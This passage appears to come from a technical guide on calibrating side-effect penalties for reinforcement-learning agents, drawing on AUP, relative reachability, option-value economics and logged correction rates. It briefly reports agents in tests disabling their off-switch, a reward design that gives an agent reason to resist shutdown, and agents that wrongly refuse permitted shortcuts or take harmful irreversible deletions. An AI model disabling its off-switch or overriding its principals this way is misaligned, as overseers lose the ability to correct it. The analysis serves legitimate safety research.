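at every step, using a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. The coefficient has a simple origin. At each step the correction arrives with chance p, and then the agent gets the full value of pursuing the revealed objective. Otherwise, with chance 1 − p, it collects the average reward and goes on. Dividing by 1 − p leaves the average reward with a weight of 1 and attainable value with a weight of p / (1 − p).

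This coefficient agrees with the arrival weight, as a calculation that isn't in the paper shows. With p at 0.01, the agent pays 0.0101 times the loss at each step after the breakage, and each step counts 0.986 times as much as the one before. The steps add up to 70.6, and 70.6 × 0.0101 = 0.71, which is w. In general

p / (1 − p) × (1 − p)γ / (1 − (1 − p)γ) = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)) = w

So a designer can charge w × G once or spread it over the steps until the correction, and the total is the same. But the spread-out charge requires the smaller discount factor (1 − p)γ. If the agent still trains with γ, the designer should use a per-step weight of (1 − γ) × w, which here is 0.0029 instead of 0.0101.

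The agreement doesn't validate the existing penalties. Turner and colleagues say they haven't derived any of them as a solution to their model, and that choosing the baseline "remains more of an art than a science". In their formula, the baseline doesn't change which policy is best. The agent can't affect what would have happened if it had never acted, so subtracting this lowers every policy's total by the same amount. The baseline matters when a method ignores gains or takes absolute values. An agent that plans over its own future learning needs no penalty coefficient, because solving the full problem already makes the trade-off.

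The choice of baseline also changes what the agent is penalised for. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. A stepwise baseline that looks ahead penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close it. With a baseline from the start of the episode, the agent is penalised only while the vase is broken. If the total penalty for the vase is 0.285 and closing the door delays a reward of 1 by one step, closing it reduces the value of that reward by 0.004 and avoids the 0.285 penalty. With a stepwise baseline, no λ makes the agent close the door, because the penalty comes before it can do so.

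A baseline from the start has the opposite fault when the agent's task is to change the world. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt keeps being penalized for the intact vase, because the vase would have broken without it, so it may put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent at every step on which the task remains complete. That reward has to exceed λD per step to work, so it needs adjusting whenever λ changes. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward that large might also make the agent ignore other side effects, and that it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

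*Be Considerate* adds its term once, when the agent finishes. If the agent breaks something a hundred steps before finishing, the penalty is discounted by a third at γ = 0.996. This is correct if the loss matters only after the agent finishes, which is roughly what the paper assumes, since other agents act after it. If a correction can arrive earlier, the penalty is too small. Adding the term at the end also gives an agent that expects it to be negative a reason never to finish. The paper shows that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some way of finishing exists.

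The 2019 AUP formula also penalizes the agent for finishing its task, which reduces the reward for finishing from 1 to 0.43 at λ = 0.57. This penalty should be zero if the principals can restart the agent. A designer using the rule should exclude it from D or let the episode continue after the goal, as Turner and colleagues did in 2022.

### Penalizing gains as well as losses

The penalty w × G covers options that an action closes. AUP also penalizes actions that open options, so that the agent doesn't gain by avoiding correction. λ therefore sets the penalty for extra ability as well as for lost options.

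Suppose an action improves the agent's position on half of its auxiliary goals by 0.2 and worsens it on the other half by 0.2. The average loss, ignoring gains, is 0.1, and the average absolute change is 0.2. If the right penalty is 0.05, λ should be 0.5 for the first measure and 0.25 for the second. If gains can offset losses, the measure is zero and no λ gives the right penalty. Because relative reachability ignores gains and AUP penalizes them, designers can't reuse a coefficient from relative reachability in AUP without adjusting it.

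Unlocking a door that leads to useful tools may raise the agent's abilities by 0.1 without lowering any of them. At λ = 0.57, the absolute measure gives this action a penalty of 0.057, although the penalty should be zero because the action closes no options. In a later version of the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all differences can keep the agent from making desirable changes. In their tests with a baseline of never acting, however, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch, while agents penalized for all differences did not.

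Disabling an off-switch is a special case for the charge because it lowers the arrival rate. If no correction can arrive, w drops to zero for every open question at once. With one object like the one in the worked case, the principals lose 0.285 when the agent blocks corrections. With ten such questions open, they lose 2.85, before counting any harm the agent then does because nobody can stop it. The increase in the agent's abilities has no particular relation to this loss. A designer could use separate coefficients for losses and gains, and base the one for gains on the loss a blocked correction would cause.

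It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. In 2022 Turner and colleagues also tried a version in which gains offset losses. It produced the same behaviour as AUP in both of their gridworlds, but neither gridworld contains an off-switch.

### The future-task reward

In the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent's bonus at each step is

β × (1 − γ) × V

where V is the average, over possible next tasks, of how well the agent could do each from its present state. V is 1 for a task that is already complete and lower for tasks that take longer to reach. When the agent finishes its current task, it receives β × V without the factor 1 − γ.

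Since γ stands for the chance that the current task continues, the task is still running after t steps with probability γ^t and ends at that step with probability 1 − γ. If V stays the same throughout, the bonuses add up to

β × V × (1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = β × V

The sum in brackets is 1 / (1 − γ), so the discount factor cancels and the total is β × V. If the agent finishes after n steps, the earlier bonuses add up to β × V × (1 − γ^n) and the final one is worth β × V × γ^n, so the total is again β × V. The agent therefore can't increase its total bonus by changing when it finishes.

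A small example in the paper's appendix shows the cancellation. The world has two states, and the agent can stay in the first or move permanently to the second. If each state is equally likely to be the goal of the next task, the appendix's formulas imply that staying is worth γ² × β / 2 more than moving. That is 0.49β at γ = 0.99 and 0.41β at γ = 0.9, so dividing the agent's horizon by ten reduces the advantage by only about a sixth. The remaining effect of discounting comes from the time it takes to move, not from the wait for the next task.

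The total weight doesn't depend on γ because the chance of a new task is tied to the discount factor. A lower γ makes the future count for less but brings the next task sooner by the same proportion. If γ includes impatience, or if the experimenters chose it to make training work, the bonus relies on an arbitrary setting to forecast when the next task will come.

The cure is to give the new task its own chance of arriving, p per step, and keep γ for discounting. This version is a new derivation, not part of the published method. At each step the agent receives

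β × p × V

and it discounts later steps by γ(1 − p). When it finishes its task, it receives β × V × p / (1 − γ(1 − p)), because finishing early doesn't make the next task arrive any sooner. The total weight is then

β × p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p at 0.01, this total is 0.09β at γ = 0.9, 0.50β at γ = 0.99 and 0.72β at γ = 0.996. The published version gives β in all three cases. The 0.72 figure is slightly higher than the arrival weight of 0.71 because here the new task can begin in the same step. With no impatience (γ = 1), the total is β for any p, and the method is the published one with p in place of 1 − γ.

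A designer who doesn't want to change the agent's discount factor can keep the published bonus and multiply β by the total weight, which gives the same charge for an option closed permanently. β before this multiplication then represents only the importance of the next task relative to the current one. If both tasks matter equally and V measures the next one in the same units of reward, this is 1, though the published search for β would not necessarily find that value.

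Krakovna and colleagues show that, in deterministic worlds, the bonus with its baseline filter creates the same incentives as a relative reachability penalty. The rule for λ therefore applies to β too. If breaking the object in the worked case lowers V by 0.5, the total weight should be 0.57. With p at 0.01 and γ at 0.996, β itself should be 0.57 / 0.72, or about 0.8. β is below 1 because V counts every reachable state as an equally likely task worth 1, which gives a loss of 0.5, while the loss is 0.4 for the jobs the principals may actually want.

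## Step four: estimating how fast the agent will learn

To set λ with the rule from step three, a designer needs the chance per step that a correction arrives. She can rarely derive it from first principles, but she can often estimate it by counting past corrections, though it is hard to decide which events to count.

### Four sources of information

An agent can learn what its principals want from scheduled reviews, unprompted corrections from users, tests, and answers to its own questions.

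Scheduled reviews come on known dates, so the designer needs only the share of past reviews that settled a question of the relevant kind. Unprompted corrections arrive irregularly, so the designer needs to estimate their rate. The agent's logs usually record these corrections.

The frequency of tests is a poor measure of how fast the agent learns, because the designer or the agent chooses when to run them. A failing test shows that some code is broken, but not whether anyone still wants the old database that the agent is about to delete, unless somebody wrote the test to check for that.

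How fast the agent learns from answers depends on how often it asks and how long people take to reply. Reply times are easy to log. If people reply in ten steps on average, a question has an arrival weight of about 0.91 at γ = 0.99, and the agent has little reason to act before it hears back. But a learning-blind agent gains nothing by asking and may lose reward if the answer spoils its plan, so a designer can't assume that it will ask.

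The evidence on whether current agents ask for clarification is limited. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-chat* that coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a developer, rarely stopped to ask in almost 18,000 logged sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that one such agent paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. Both findings can be true because people don't interrupt often either. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, they interrupted in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and the agent's response.

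### Counting corrections

Users push back against an agent far more often than they interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found corrections, rejections or reports of failure in 45.7% of turns. Their data contain about 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls (single actions such as editing a file), or roughly nine calls per prompt. If each tool call is a step, users push back about once every 19 steps. At γ = 0.99, the arrival weight would then be 0.84.

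Much of this pushback, however, has no bearing on whether the agent should keep an option open. For example, a report that a program crashes only gives the agent information about the program. Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by the user's behaviour, and one of their types, the "mind changer", redirects the goal partway through. These users account for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. An average session has about 111 tool calls, so even the higher figure means only one such session in about 1,400 steps, which gives a weight of 0.07.

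The right number probably lies between 0.07 and 0.84. Some ordinary corrections reveal that the agent misunderstood what to keep, and a designer has to read a sample to find out how many. She should also be careful about applying these rates to her own agent, because the developers work on public code and chose to have their sessions logged. Language models also did the labelling, although the researchers checked them against human labels.

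The rate also depends on the agent. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests coding agents with simulated users who follow the requests from real sessions. It measures how much steering each agent needs, giving explicit corrections full weight and nudges less. Most of the variation comes from differences between agents, so a designer should estimate the rate again when she replaces the model.

A better agent receives fewer corrections because it makes fewer mistakes, but people don't necessarily take longer to settle any particular question. A designer should therefore divide the number of questions settled by the steps during which a question was open, not by all steps. Suppose she searches the logs and finds 40 occasions on which the instructions left open whether the principals wanted to keep something. She adds up the steps from when each question arose until someone settled it or the session ended,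 and gets 6,000. People settled 12 of the questions, so the rate is 0.002 per step and the weight is 0.17. If she had divided by all 50,000 steps in the logs, the weight would have been 0.02.

### From a count to a weight

A raw count breaks down when it is small. An agent that has received no corrections in 50 steps has a counted rate of zero, which would remove the whole charge for lost options. The standard remedy in Bayesian statistics is to start from a prior, a distribution over the possible rates that expresses what the designer believed before counting. A Gamma prior is convenient for rates. It has two parameters, a and b, and works as if she had already seen a corrections in b steps. After she observes k corrections in n further steps, the distribution is again a Gamma, with parameters a + k and b + n, and the expected rate is

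(a + k) / (b + n)

To get the arrival weight, the designer should average w over the possible rates. If α and β stand for the updated parameters, the chance that no correction arrives within t steps is (β / (β + t))^α, and the average weight is

w = 1 − r × ∫ e^(−rt) × (β / (β + t))^α dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity and r = −ln γ, about 0.01005 at γ = 0.99. A spreadsheet can add this up. The table uses invented counts and a prior worth one correction in 100 steps.

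| Corrections observed | Expected rate | Weight at the expected rate | Weight averaged over rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| no data yet | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0 in 900 steps | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 3 in 900 steps | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 9 in 900 steps | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Averaging matters most at the start, when the designer has only the prior. With a few hundred steps of data it hardly matters, and she can put the expected rate into the simple formula. The prior keeps some influence as long as no corrections arrive. After 900 steps without a correction, the expected rate is about 0.0011 with a b of 10 and about 0.0005 with a b of 1,000. Logs from a similar agent are a good source for the prior, and if the designer doubts the similarity, she can shrink a and b by the same factor to give the logs less influence.

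### When the rate could be very different

When the designer can't tell which of two quite different situations she is in, averaging the weights can give a very different result from computing one weight from the average correction rate. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent is equally likely to work for a team that corrects it about once in ten steps or one that does so once in a thousand. The weights for the two teams are 0.91 and 0.09, which average 0.50. The average correction rate is 0.0505, which gives a weight of 0.83.

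Averaging w over the possible correction rates always gives a lower weight than computing w from the average rate, because w rises steeply when corrections are rare and then flattens. Going from one correction in ten steps to one in five adds very little weight, while going from one in ten to one in a thousand removes most of it. In the worked case of step three, where the gain from learning is 0.4 and the measured penalty D is 0.5, λ should be 0.40. A designer who used the average rate would set it to 0.67.

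If she can find out which team the agent works for, she should use a separate coefficient for each team. The coefficients would be 0.73 and 0.07, so a λ of 0.40 is far from both.

### What silence shows

The agent gradually learns from experience which team it has. An attentive team would go 20 steps without a correction only 12% of the time. After 20 such steps, the probability that the team is attentive falls from 50% to about 11%, and the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.18. After 50 steps without a correction, the weight is 0.09, almost what it would be if the agent knew it had the slow team.

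This also limits how long an agent should wait. The robot from step two would save 0.02 per step by clearing the vase from its path, and its gain from learning is 5, so waiting is worthwhile while the chance of a correction at the next step is above about 0.004. If the two teams are equally likely at the start, the expected chance drops below that after about 33 steps in which the owner says nothing, and the robot should then stop waiting.

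The agent can also learn about its principals' wishes when they say nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this kind of learning in society's adoption of a technology such as generative AI. The technology may lead to a disaster, which would arrive at a constant average rate. The longer society goes without one, the less likely it is that one is coming. In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and it would take 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8%.

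The inference works because a disaster in their model is visible when it happens. An agent's principals may object to something and never notice that it happened. A formula from Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, allows for this. If q is the probability of harm before the silence, and x is the chance that a harm would have come to light by now, the probability after the silence is

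q(1 − x) / (q(1 − x) + 1 − q)

If x is zero, silence doesn't change the probability that the principals want the object, which is 0.4 in the worked case. If somebody has looked at the agent's plan closely enough to speak up nine times in ten when the principals want the object, their silence lowers that probability to 0.06, and the gain from learning also falls from 0.4 to 0.06. If they would have spoken up only one time in ten, their silence lowers the probability only to 0.375.

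A designer therefore has to know how closely people were watching, and approvals are a poor measure of that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a stretch without interruptions could mean that the user was watching and saw no problem, or that the user wasn't watching.

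Both explanations lower the penalty for lost options. If people looked and had no objection, the object is probably unwanted, so the expected damage H falls along with the arrival weight. If nobody looked, it is as uncertain as before whether the object is wanted, and only the arrival weight falls. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the lowest penalty to an agent that nobody checks, which is hard to accept. Scheduling a review 50 steps ahead would raise the weight to 0.61, and the principals can compare the cost of the review with what it would save them.

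### Corrections that may be wrong

So far each correction has been true and complete. If corrections are sometimes wrong, the agent gains less from learning, and the gain falls by a larger percentage than the error rate. In the meadow example, a report that is always right is worth 2.4, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 1.2. Each further ten-point drop in accuracy lowers the value by 0.6, to 0.6 at 70% and zero at 60%.

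That last report is still informative, because a finding that the plant is useful raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.5. But even at 0.5, the untouched meadow is worth 6 on average, the same as building, so the report never gives the company a reason to change its plan.

A second report adds little. If two independent reports are each right 80% of the time, the company should keep the meadow only if both are favourable, and the gain rises from 1.2 with one report to about 1.4 with two. If the reports disagree, the company's estimate is the same as it was before either report.

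Speed can largely make up for poor accuracy. With γ at 0.99, an automatic check that arrives with a chance of 0.1 per step and is right 80% of the time contributes 0.91 × 1.2, or 1.09, to the charge. A human reviewer who is always right but arrives with a chance of 0.01 per step contributes 0.50 × 2.4, or about 1.2. Designers can estimate accuracy from logs by counting how often people later reversed a correction, though this misses mistakes nobody noticed.

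### Where the gain from learning comes from

Logs help less with G, because they record what people changed but not what the change was worth. Economists face the same problem with wild land, and Fisher and Hanemann's corn example shows how they estimate its value. Fisher and Hanemann simplified published estimates of US corn supply and demand. Under those estimates, no farmer would grow corn for less than about $1.97 a bushel. They assumed that in the best case a new variety would lower this to $1.25. The $6.82 billion for preservation in step one is the combined yearly benefit to growers and buyers from that fall in cost.

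The remaining inputs, including the odds for both uses of the land, were assumptions. Fisher and Hanemann simply set the best case for development at the same order of magnitude as the best case for preservation. They also admitted to "cheating", because botanists had already found the wild grass by the time they wrote. They suggested reading the result as the option's value in 1976, the year before the discovery. They said that in a real case somebody would have to study the area, list its species and guess at the odds.

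A designer can split the estimate in the same way. She can often estimate the payoff of a job that uses the object, for example from what the principals paid for similar work. The probability that they will want the job is a judgement, and she should try several values to see how much λ changes. In the worked case, lowering the probability from 0.4 to 0.2 halves the gain from learning and therefore λ.

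The other method Fisher and Hanemann propose is to ask the decision maker roughly what she would pay for information that arrives before she has to choose, assuming she hasn't closed the option in the meantime. Without that assumption, her answer would be the ordinary value of information, which can be lower than the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann also warn that what a planner would pay for the information may differ from what she would accept to go without it, unless money can fully make up for whatever is at stake. For example, an agent's principals might well give two different answers about a family photograph.

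### Information that comes only from acting

All these estimates assume that the agent will get new information whether or not it acts. If the information comes only after the agent acts, the penalty can shrink or change sign.

In the storeroom example, a robot clears out twenty old crates that are all alike. Their owner wants either all of them, with probability 0.4, or none. Scrapping a crate frees space worth 1 but loses 2 if she wanted it, so it is worth 0.2 on average. If the robot first learned what she wants, it would scrap the crates only if she didn't want them, which is worth 0.6 per crate on average. The gain from learning is therefore 0.4 per crate.

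If the owner is about to say what she wants, scrapping one crate now loses that gain, and the charge should be 0.4. If she will instead say nothing until she notices that a crate is missing, waiting teaches the robot nothing, while scrapping one crate reveals what to do with the other nineteen. That information is worth 19 × 0.4 = 7.6, so the charge on the first crate should be −7.6. Even if the probability that she wants the crates were 0.6, so that scrapping one lost 0.2 on average, scrapping the first would still be well worth it.

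In general, let w be the arrival weight if the agent waits, v the weight if it acts on one item, and n the number of similar items. Ignoring whatever waiting itself costs, the charge on the first item is

G × (n × w − (n − 1) × v)

With a single item, the second term disappears and the charge is w × G, however much the agent learns by acting, because the information comes too late to save the only vase. If the agent learns immediately from acting, the charge is positive only when w is above 0.5 for two items, or above 0.95 for twenty. This formula extends the step-three rule for this reference and is not a published result. It also leaves out expected damage, which designers must add for each item. If a crate might contain something that would injure a worker, the information is unlikely to be worth the risk.

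A negative penalty also rewards the agent for breaking things, and few designers should want to train an agent with one. The agent can usually learn in another way. Fisher and Hanemann observe that even when a plan to develop some land prompts people to study it, the information comes from the study, not the development. The robot in the storeroom, for example, can ask about the crates or leave one by the door where the owner will see it.

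If the agent can learn only by acting, the next question is how much action it needs to take. A. Myrick Freeman's model assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. In that case, the smallest possible development is enough, and the penalty should still apply to anything beyond it. If information grows more gradually with development, an intermediate amount may be best.

### Adopting AI while learning about its harms

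Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree about this assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning comes with time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. They also assume that half of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back after a disaster. In their example, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption is slower in the second case because the technology would also do more damage if it turned out to be harmful, and this outweighs the benefit of faster growth.

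Gans assumes the opposite, that harms are discovered only through use. In his two-period model, a regulator chooses how widely to allow AI in each period, and wider use makes any harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose full adoption yields a benefit of 1 per period, the harm causes a loss of 3 if it exists, and the discount factor is 0.9. When learning depends on time instead of use, a harm has a 50% chance of being found before the second period. The table shows the optimal level of first-period adoption in the model.

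| Chance of harm | Can adoption be reversed? | No learning | Learning with time | Learning through use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no | full | none | 59% |
| 0.35 | no | none | none | 46% |
| 0.35 | yes | none | none | full |

In the first row, learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, but less so when the information comes from using the technology. In the second row, a regulator who would otherwise reject the technology allows some use to learn about the risks. These figures come from applying invented numbers to Gans's payoffs. The threshold formulas in his 2024 draft would permit adoption at higher risks, apparently because of algebra errors, but the direction of his results does not change.

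Acemoglu and Lensman call their assumption a simplification. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but add that it could also increase the risk. Most agents probably learn both before and after acting, since a reviewer can judge a plan in advance but notices some problems only once the work is in use.

### Small steps and pilots

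If acting does bring information, the agent can often act a little at a time. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) analyse an investor who can add money to a project gradually but never take it out. The project is either good or bad, and she watches a noisy signal of which it is. The signal becomes clearer as her total investment grows.

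Under certain conditions on how quickly the signal improves, the best plan is to invest in small increments, each requiring more confidence than the one before. In one example, the project breaks even when the chance that it is good is 50%, and the investor should make the first small investments when the chance is lower than that. She expects to lose money on those, but they let her learn faster whether to make the later ones. A charge on an agent should follow the same pattern, starting low and rising as less remains to be decided. In the crate example, the charge rises from −7.6 for the first crate to zero for the last, when there are no others left to learn about.

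A pilot goes further because it aims to separate learning from commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a firm considering AI. The firm can deploy now, at a cost it can't recover, and capture only part of any later improvement in the technology. It can wait and decide later. Or it can pay for a pilot that earns nothing now but makes a later deployment more productive. The pilot beats waiting when it costs less than the discounted value it adds to the later decision.

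In one of Tewari's illustrations, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and the pilot 0.117. The pilot costs 0.12, and it would still be better than waiting at a cost of up to about 0.22. If the firm could upgrade its system easily, capturing 80% of later improvements instead of 20%, deploying at once would be worth 0.358 and would be the best option. If less progress is expected, the pilot is worse than waiting, because the firm is unlikely to use what it has learned.

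Tewari's numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and he works for a firm that invests in AI companies. His model assumes that a pilot produces a known amount of know-how. A real pilot may teach nothing, or reveal that the project is a bad idea, and he acknowledges that the model leaves this out. For an agent, pilots that can reveal a bad idea matter more than pilots that only build know-how. For example, an agent might migrate one customer's records, keeping a copy, before it touches the other thousand customers' records. Because of the copy, the trial loses few options and D stays close to zero, so an ordinary penalty already permits it and the designer doesn't need a negative one.

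## What goes wrong when the coefficient is held constant

A designer who sets λ once and never updates it assumes that corrections will keep arriving at the same rate. That rate can easily change by a factor of ten or more, and the kind of mistakes the agent then makes depends on whether the rate rose or fell.

### A deployment in two phases

In this invented example, an agent tidies a company's file store. It can sometimes save time with a shortcut that permanently deletes a folder somebody may still want, and it must take the shortcut immediately or not at all. The gain from learning, G, is the same for every folder, so a shortcut's value can be stated as a fraction of G. The discount factor is 0.99. The designer expects a correction about any given folder to arrive with probability 0.01 per step, which gives an arrival weight of 0.50, and she sets the coefficient so that the penalty for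 deleting a folder is 0.50G.

In the first weeks, the staff check the agent's work closely, and the chance of a correction is 0.05 per step. Later they mostly stop checking, and the chance falls to 0.001.

| Phase | Chance of a correction per step | Right charge | What the agent gets wrong | Average loss per shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.83G | takes shortcuts worth 0.50G to 0.83G | 0.056G |
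| As tuned | 0.01 | 0.50G | nothing | 0 |
| Late | 0.001 | 0.09G | refuses shortcuts worth 0.09G to 0.50G | 0.083G |

The last column assumes that shortcut values are spread evenly between zero and G. Early on, the agent ends up 0.042G worse off per shortcut offered than if it never took one, because its losses on shortcuts worth 0.50G to 0.83G exceed its gains on those worth more. In the late phase it still gains from shortcuts, but a fifth less than it could have.

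Choosing a better constant would barely help. If both phases offer the same number of shortcuts, the best constant charge is 0.46G, which reduces the average loss over the two phases only from 0.0695G to 0.0688G. In the worked case of step three, where G is 0.4 and the measured penalty D is 0.5, λ should start at 0.67 and drop to 0.07, but the designer holds it at 0.40.

People notice the early mistakes because they ask for folders that no longer exist. The late mistakes are very hard to notice, since nobody complains about a shortcut the agent didn't take. The file store fills up and jobs take longer, but the only direct evidence is a log of refused shortcuts, compared with a record of whether anyone opened the folders again. A designer who responds to complaints will therefore tend to raise the coefficient early, shortly before it should fall. If she raises the charge to 0.83G and leaves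 it there, the agent misses about two thirds of the available gain in the late phase instead of a fifth.

The rate of corrections doesn't have to fall over time. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did. If corrections follow the same pattern, an agent with a constant coefficient will wrongly refuse shortcuts early on and wrongly take them later.

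When a step lasts a minute, few principals are impatient enough to justify a discount factor of 0.99. But the same numbers hold for perfectly patient principals if each folder has a 1% chance per step of becoming useless, for example because its contents go out of date. Without discounting or this risk, keeping the penalty on one-off shortcuts constant does little harm. For actions that give a small reward at every step, however, the threshold from step two, γpG, still falls from 0.05G early to 0.001G late, no matter how patient the principals are.

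### After the question is settled

Suppose somebody tells the agent that nobody wants the old project folders. The gain from learning about them is now zero, so the penalty for deleting them should be zero too. With a constant coefficient, the penalty stays at its old value, which is 0.2 in the worked case at a weight of 0.50. If the staff release fifty folders and deleting each would save 0.1, the agent keeps them all and forgoes a total reward of 5.

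If the staff do want a folder, deleting it loses the job that needs it, which is worth 1 more than the default job. If the designers add that job to the reward function, the agent already counts the loss of 1, and the leftover penalty of 0.2 makes it refuse shortcuts worth between 1 and 1.2 that it should take. If they don't add it, the agent counts only the penalty of 0.2, so it takes shortcuts worth between 0.2 and 1 that it should refuse.

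This can't happen in the 2022 model by Turner and colleagues. They prove that once the human has revealed the true reward function, the agent should follow the best policy for it, so the penalty applies only before then. But their human reveals everything in one message. In the file store, one message settles one question, so the penalty should vanish for the folders that question concerns and stay for the others, which is impossible with a single coefficient for all the folders.

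With a constant coefficient, an agent keeps working around something after people have told it that it doesn't need to. Users end up giving the same permission two or three times, which is easy to count in the agent's logs.

### Just before a review

With a review every hundred steps, the arrival weight climbs from 0.37 to 0.99 between reviews, as step two showed. A designer who knows only that corrections come about once in a hundred steps will use a constant 0.50, which is too high for about the first thirty steps of each cycle and too low for the rest.

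A shortcut worth 0.6G is a good choice just after a review. Ten steps before the next review, the right penalty is 0.90G, so the same shortcut loses 0.30G on average. An agent with a constant penalty of 0.50G takes the shortcut both times, even though in the second case the people who could say whether the folder matters are about to look at it.

To check for this, a designer can plot irreversible actions against the number of steps left until the next review. If shortcuts are spread evenly as before, an agent facing the right charge would take about 63% of them just after a review and 1% just before the next. An agent facing a constant charge takes about half of them throughout, so the plot is flat. Reviewers will also find a run of deletions from the last hour that could easily have waited.

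### Unlike options under one number

Suppose the storeroom robot from step four comes across vases and empty cartons. The owner will look at the vases next week and say which ones she wants, but nobody will ever consider the cartons. Both score 0.5 on the penalty measure, because breaking a vase and crushing a carton rule out about the same number of later situations. The robot should not break a vase to save 0.25, which requires λ above 0.5. It should crush a carton to save 0.1, which requires λ below 0.2, so no single value of λ works for both.

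If the designer lowers λ because the robot is steering carefully around rubbish, the robot starts to break vases. If she raises λ again, it goes back to protecting cartons. Switching between these two problems is a sign that the options differ in how much anyone will learn about them, which further tuning of λ won't fix. Weighting the auxiliary goals, as in step three, corrects for differences in the gain from learning, but it corrects for differences in timing only if the designer also weights by the arrival rate.

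A single coefficient can be enough to enforce a safety limit without being enough to penalize lost options correctly. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often limit a quantity such as the number of collisions, and let training adjust a coefficient on it, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the agent stays within the limit. *EigenSafe* (2025), which describes a method for estimating how safe a learned controller is, notes that in theory its multiplier should vary with the situation and the action. In practice, a single number was enough, because it grew during training until it enforced the constraint. A multiplier that is too large for some situations still enforces the limit, and the agent only loses reward. A penalty for lost options is meant to let the agent take shortcuts that are worth more than the option, so its coefficient can be too large as well as too small.

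### From short episodes to long deployments

Training episodes are usually much shorter than deployments. Suppose a designer tunes λ in 20-step episodes by picking the value that earns the most true reward by the end of the episode. With γ at 0.99 and a correction chance of 0.01 per step, most corrections would arrive after the episode ends and so would not count toward that reward. The arrival weight is 0.16 within the episode but 0.50 in a deployment of thousands of steps, so an agent deployed with the tuned λ takes shortcuts worth 0.16G to 0.50G that it should refuse.

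If the baseline causes the penalty to repeat at every step, the error is reversed. A per-step penalty that totals 0.16G over 20 steps totals 0.90G over a very long deployment, so the agent refuses shortcuts worth 0.50G to 0.90G that it should take.

When the coefficient is held constant, the agent passes its tests and then behaves differently in long runs. If the penalty is applied once, the agent starts to cause damage that it never caused in testing. If the penalty is applied repeatedly, the agent does its job in testing but later becomes timid or idle. A designer can look for both problems before release by running the same agent in episodes of 20, 200 and 2,000 steps and counting its irreversible actions.

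Published experiments offer little direct evidence on the effects of holding the coefficient constant. The closest are the 2022 experiments by Turner and colleagues, which include a correction, but always at step 10 of a 20-step episode and with λ = 0.01. At their discount factor of 0.996, a correction 10 steps away has a weight of 0.96 and one 500 steps away has a weight of 0.13. If 0.01 were the right value at 10 steps, it would be about seven times too high at 500.

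Testing can also be narrower than use when the agent trains on only a few levels. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* varied the number of training levels and found that side effects tended to increase with it. With unlimited levels, every tested version of the penalty still did better than no penalty.

### One value carried across several tasks

More evidence exists about using the same coefficient across tasks. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25% of the maximum, so that the motors would last longer. Some agents had a constant penalty coefficient for torque. For others, the coefficient rose during training when the robot was over the limit and fell when it was under. The table gives reward, then torque.

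| Robot | No penalty | Constant λ of 0.1 | Learned coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 / 30.4% | 16.5 / 32.8% | 72.7 / 24% |
| Walker2d | 3364.1 / 24.6% | 823.5 / 13.6% | 591.6 / 25.2% |
| Hopper | 2610.7 / 31.5% | 865.9 / 15.7% | 1138.5 / 26% |
| Humanoid | 617.1 / 28.6% | 1151.8 / 28.5% | 606.1 / 24.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2989.5 / 37.8% | −0.4 / 13.87% | 1547.1 / 26.7% |
| Ant | 1313.1 / 36.7% | 1012.2 / 16.6% | 1031.5 / 15.2% |

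The same λ of 0.1 left Swimmer and Humanoid over the limit, stopped HalfCheetah from earning any reward, and worked about as well as the learned coefficient for Ant. Walker2d was already within the limit without a penalty, so the constant penalty needlessly cut its reward by three quarters. The learned coefficient did even worse on Walker2d, and it also left three of the robots slightly over the limit.

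The paper explains the differences partly by how much reward each robot can earn. A robot that earns more needs a larger coefficient before the penalty affects its behavior. That fits some of the rows but not HalfCheetah, which earned nearly the most without a penalty, yet its reward collapsed at a coefficient of 0.1. The paper's other explanation probably fits HalfCheetah better. Early in training a robot earns little, so a penalty that would be moderate later outweighs the reward, and the robot learns to satisfy the limit but never improves beyond that.

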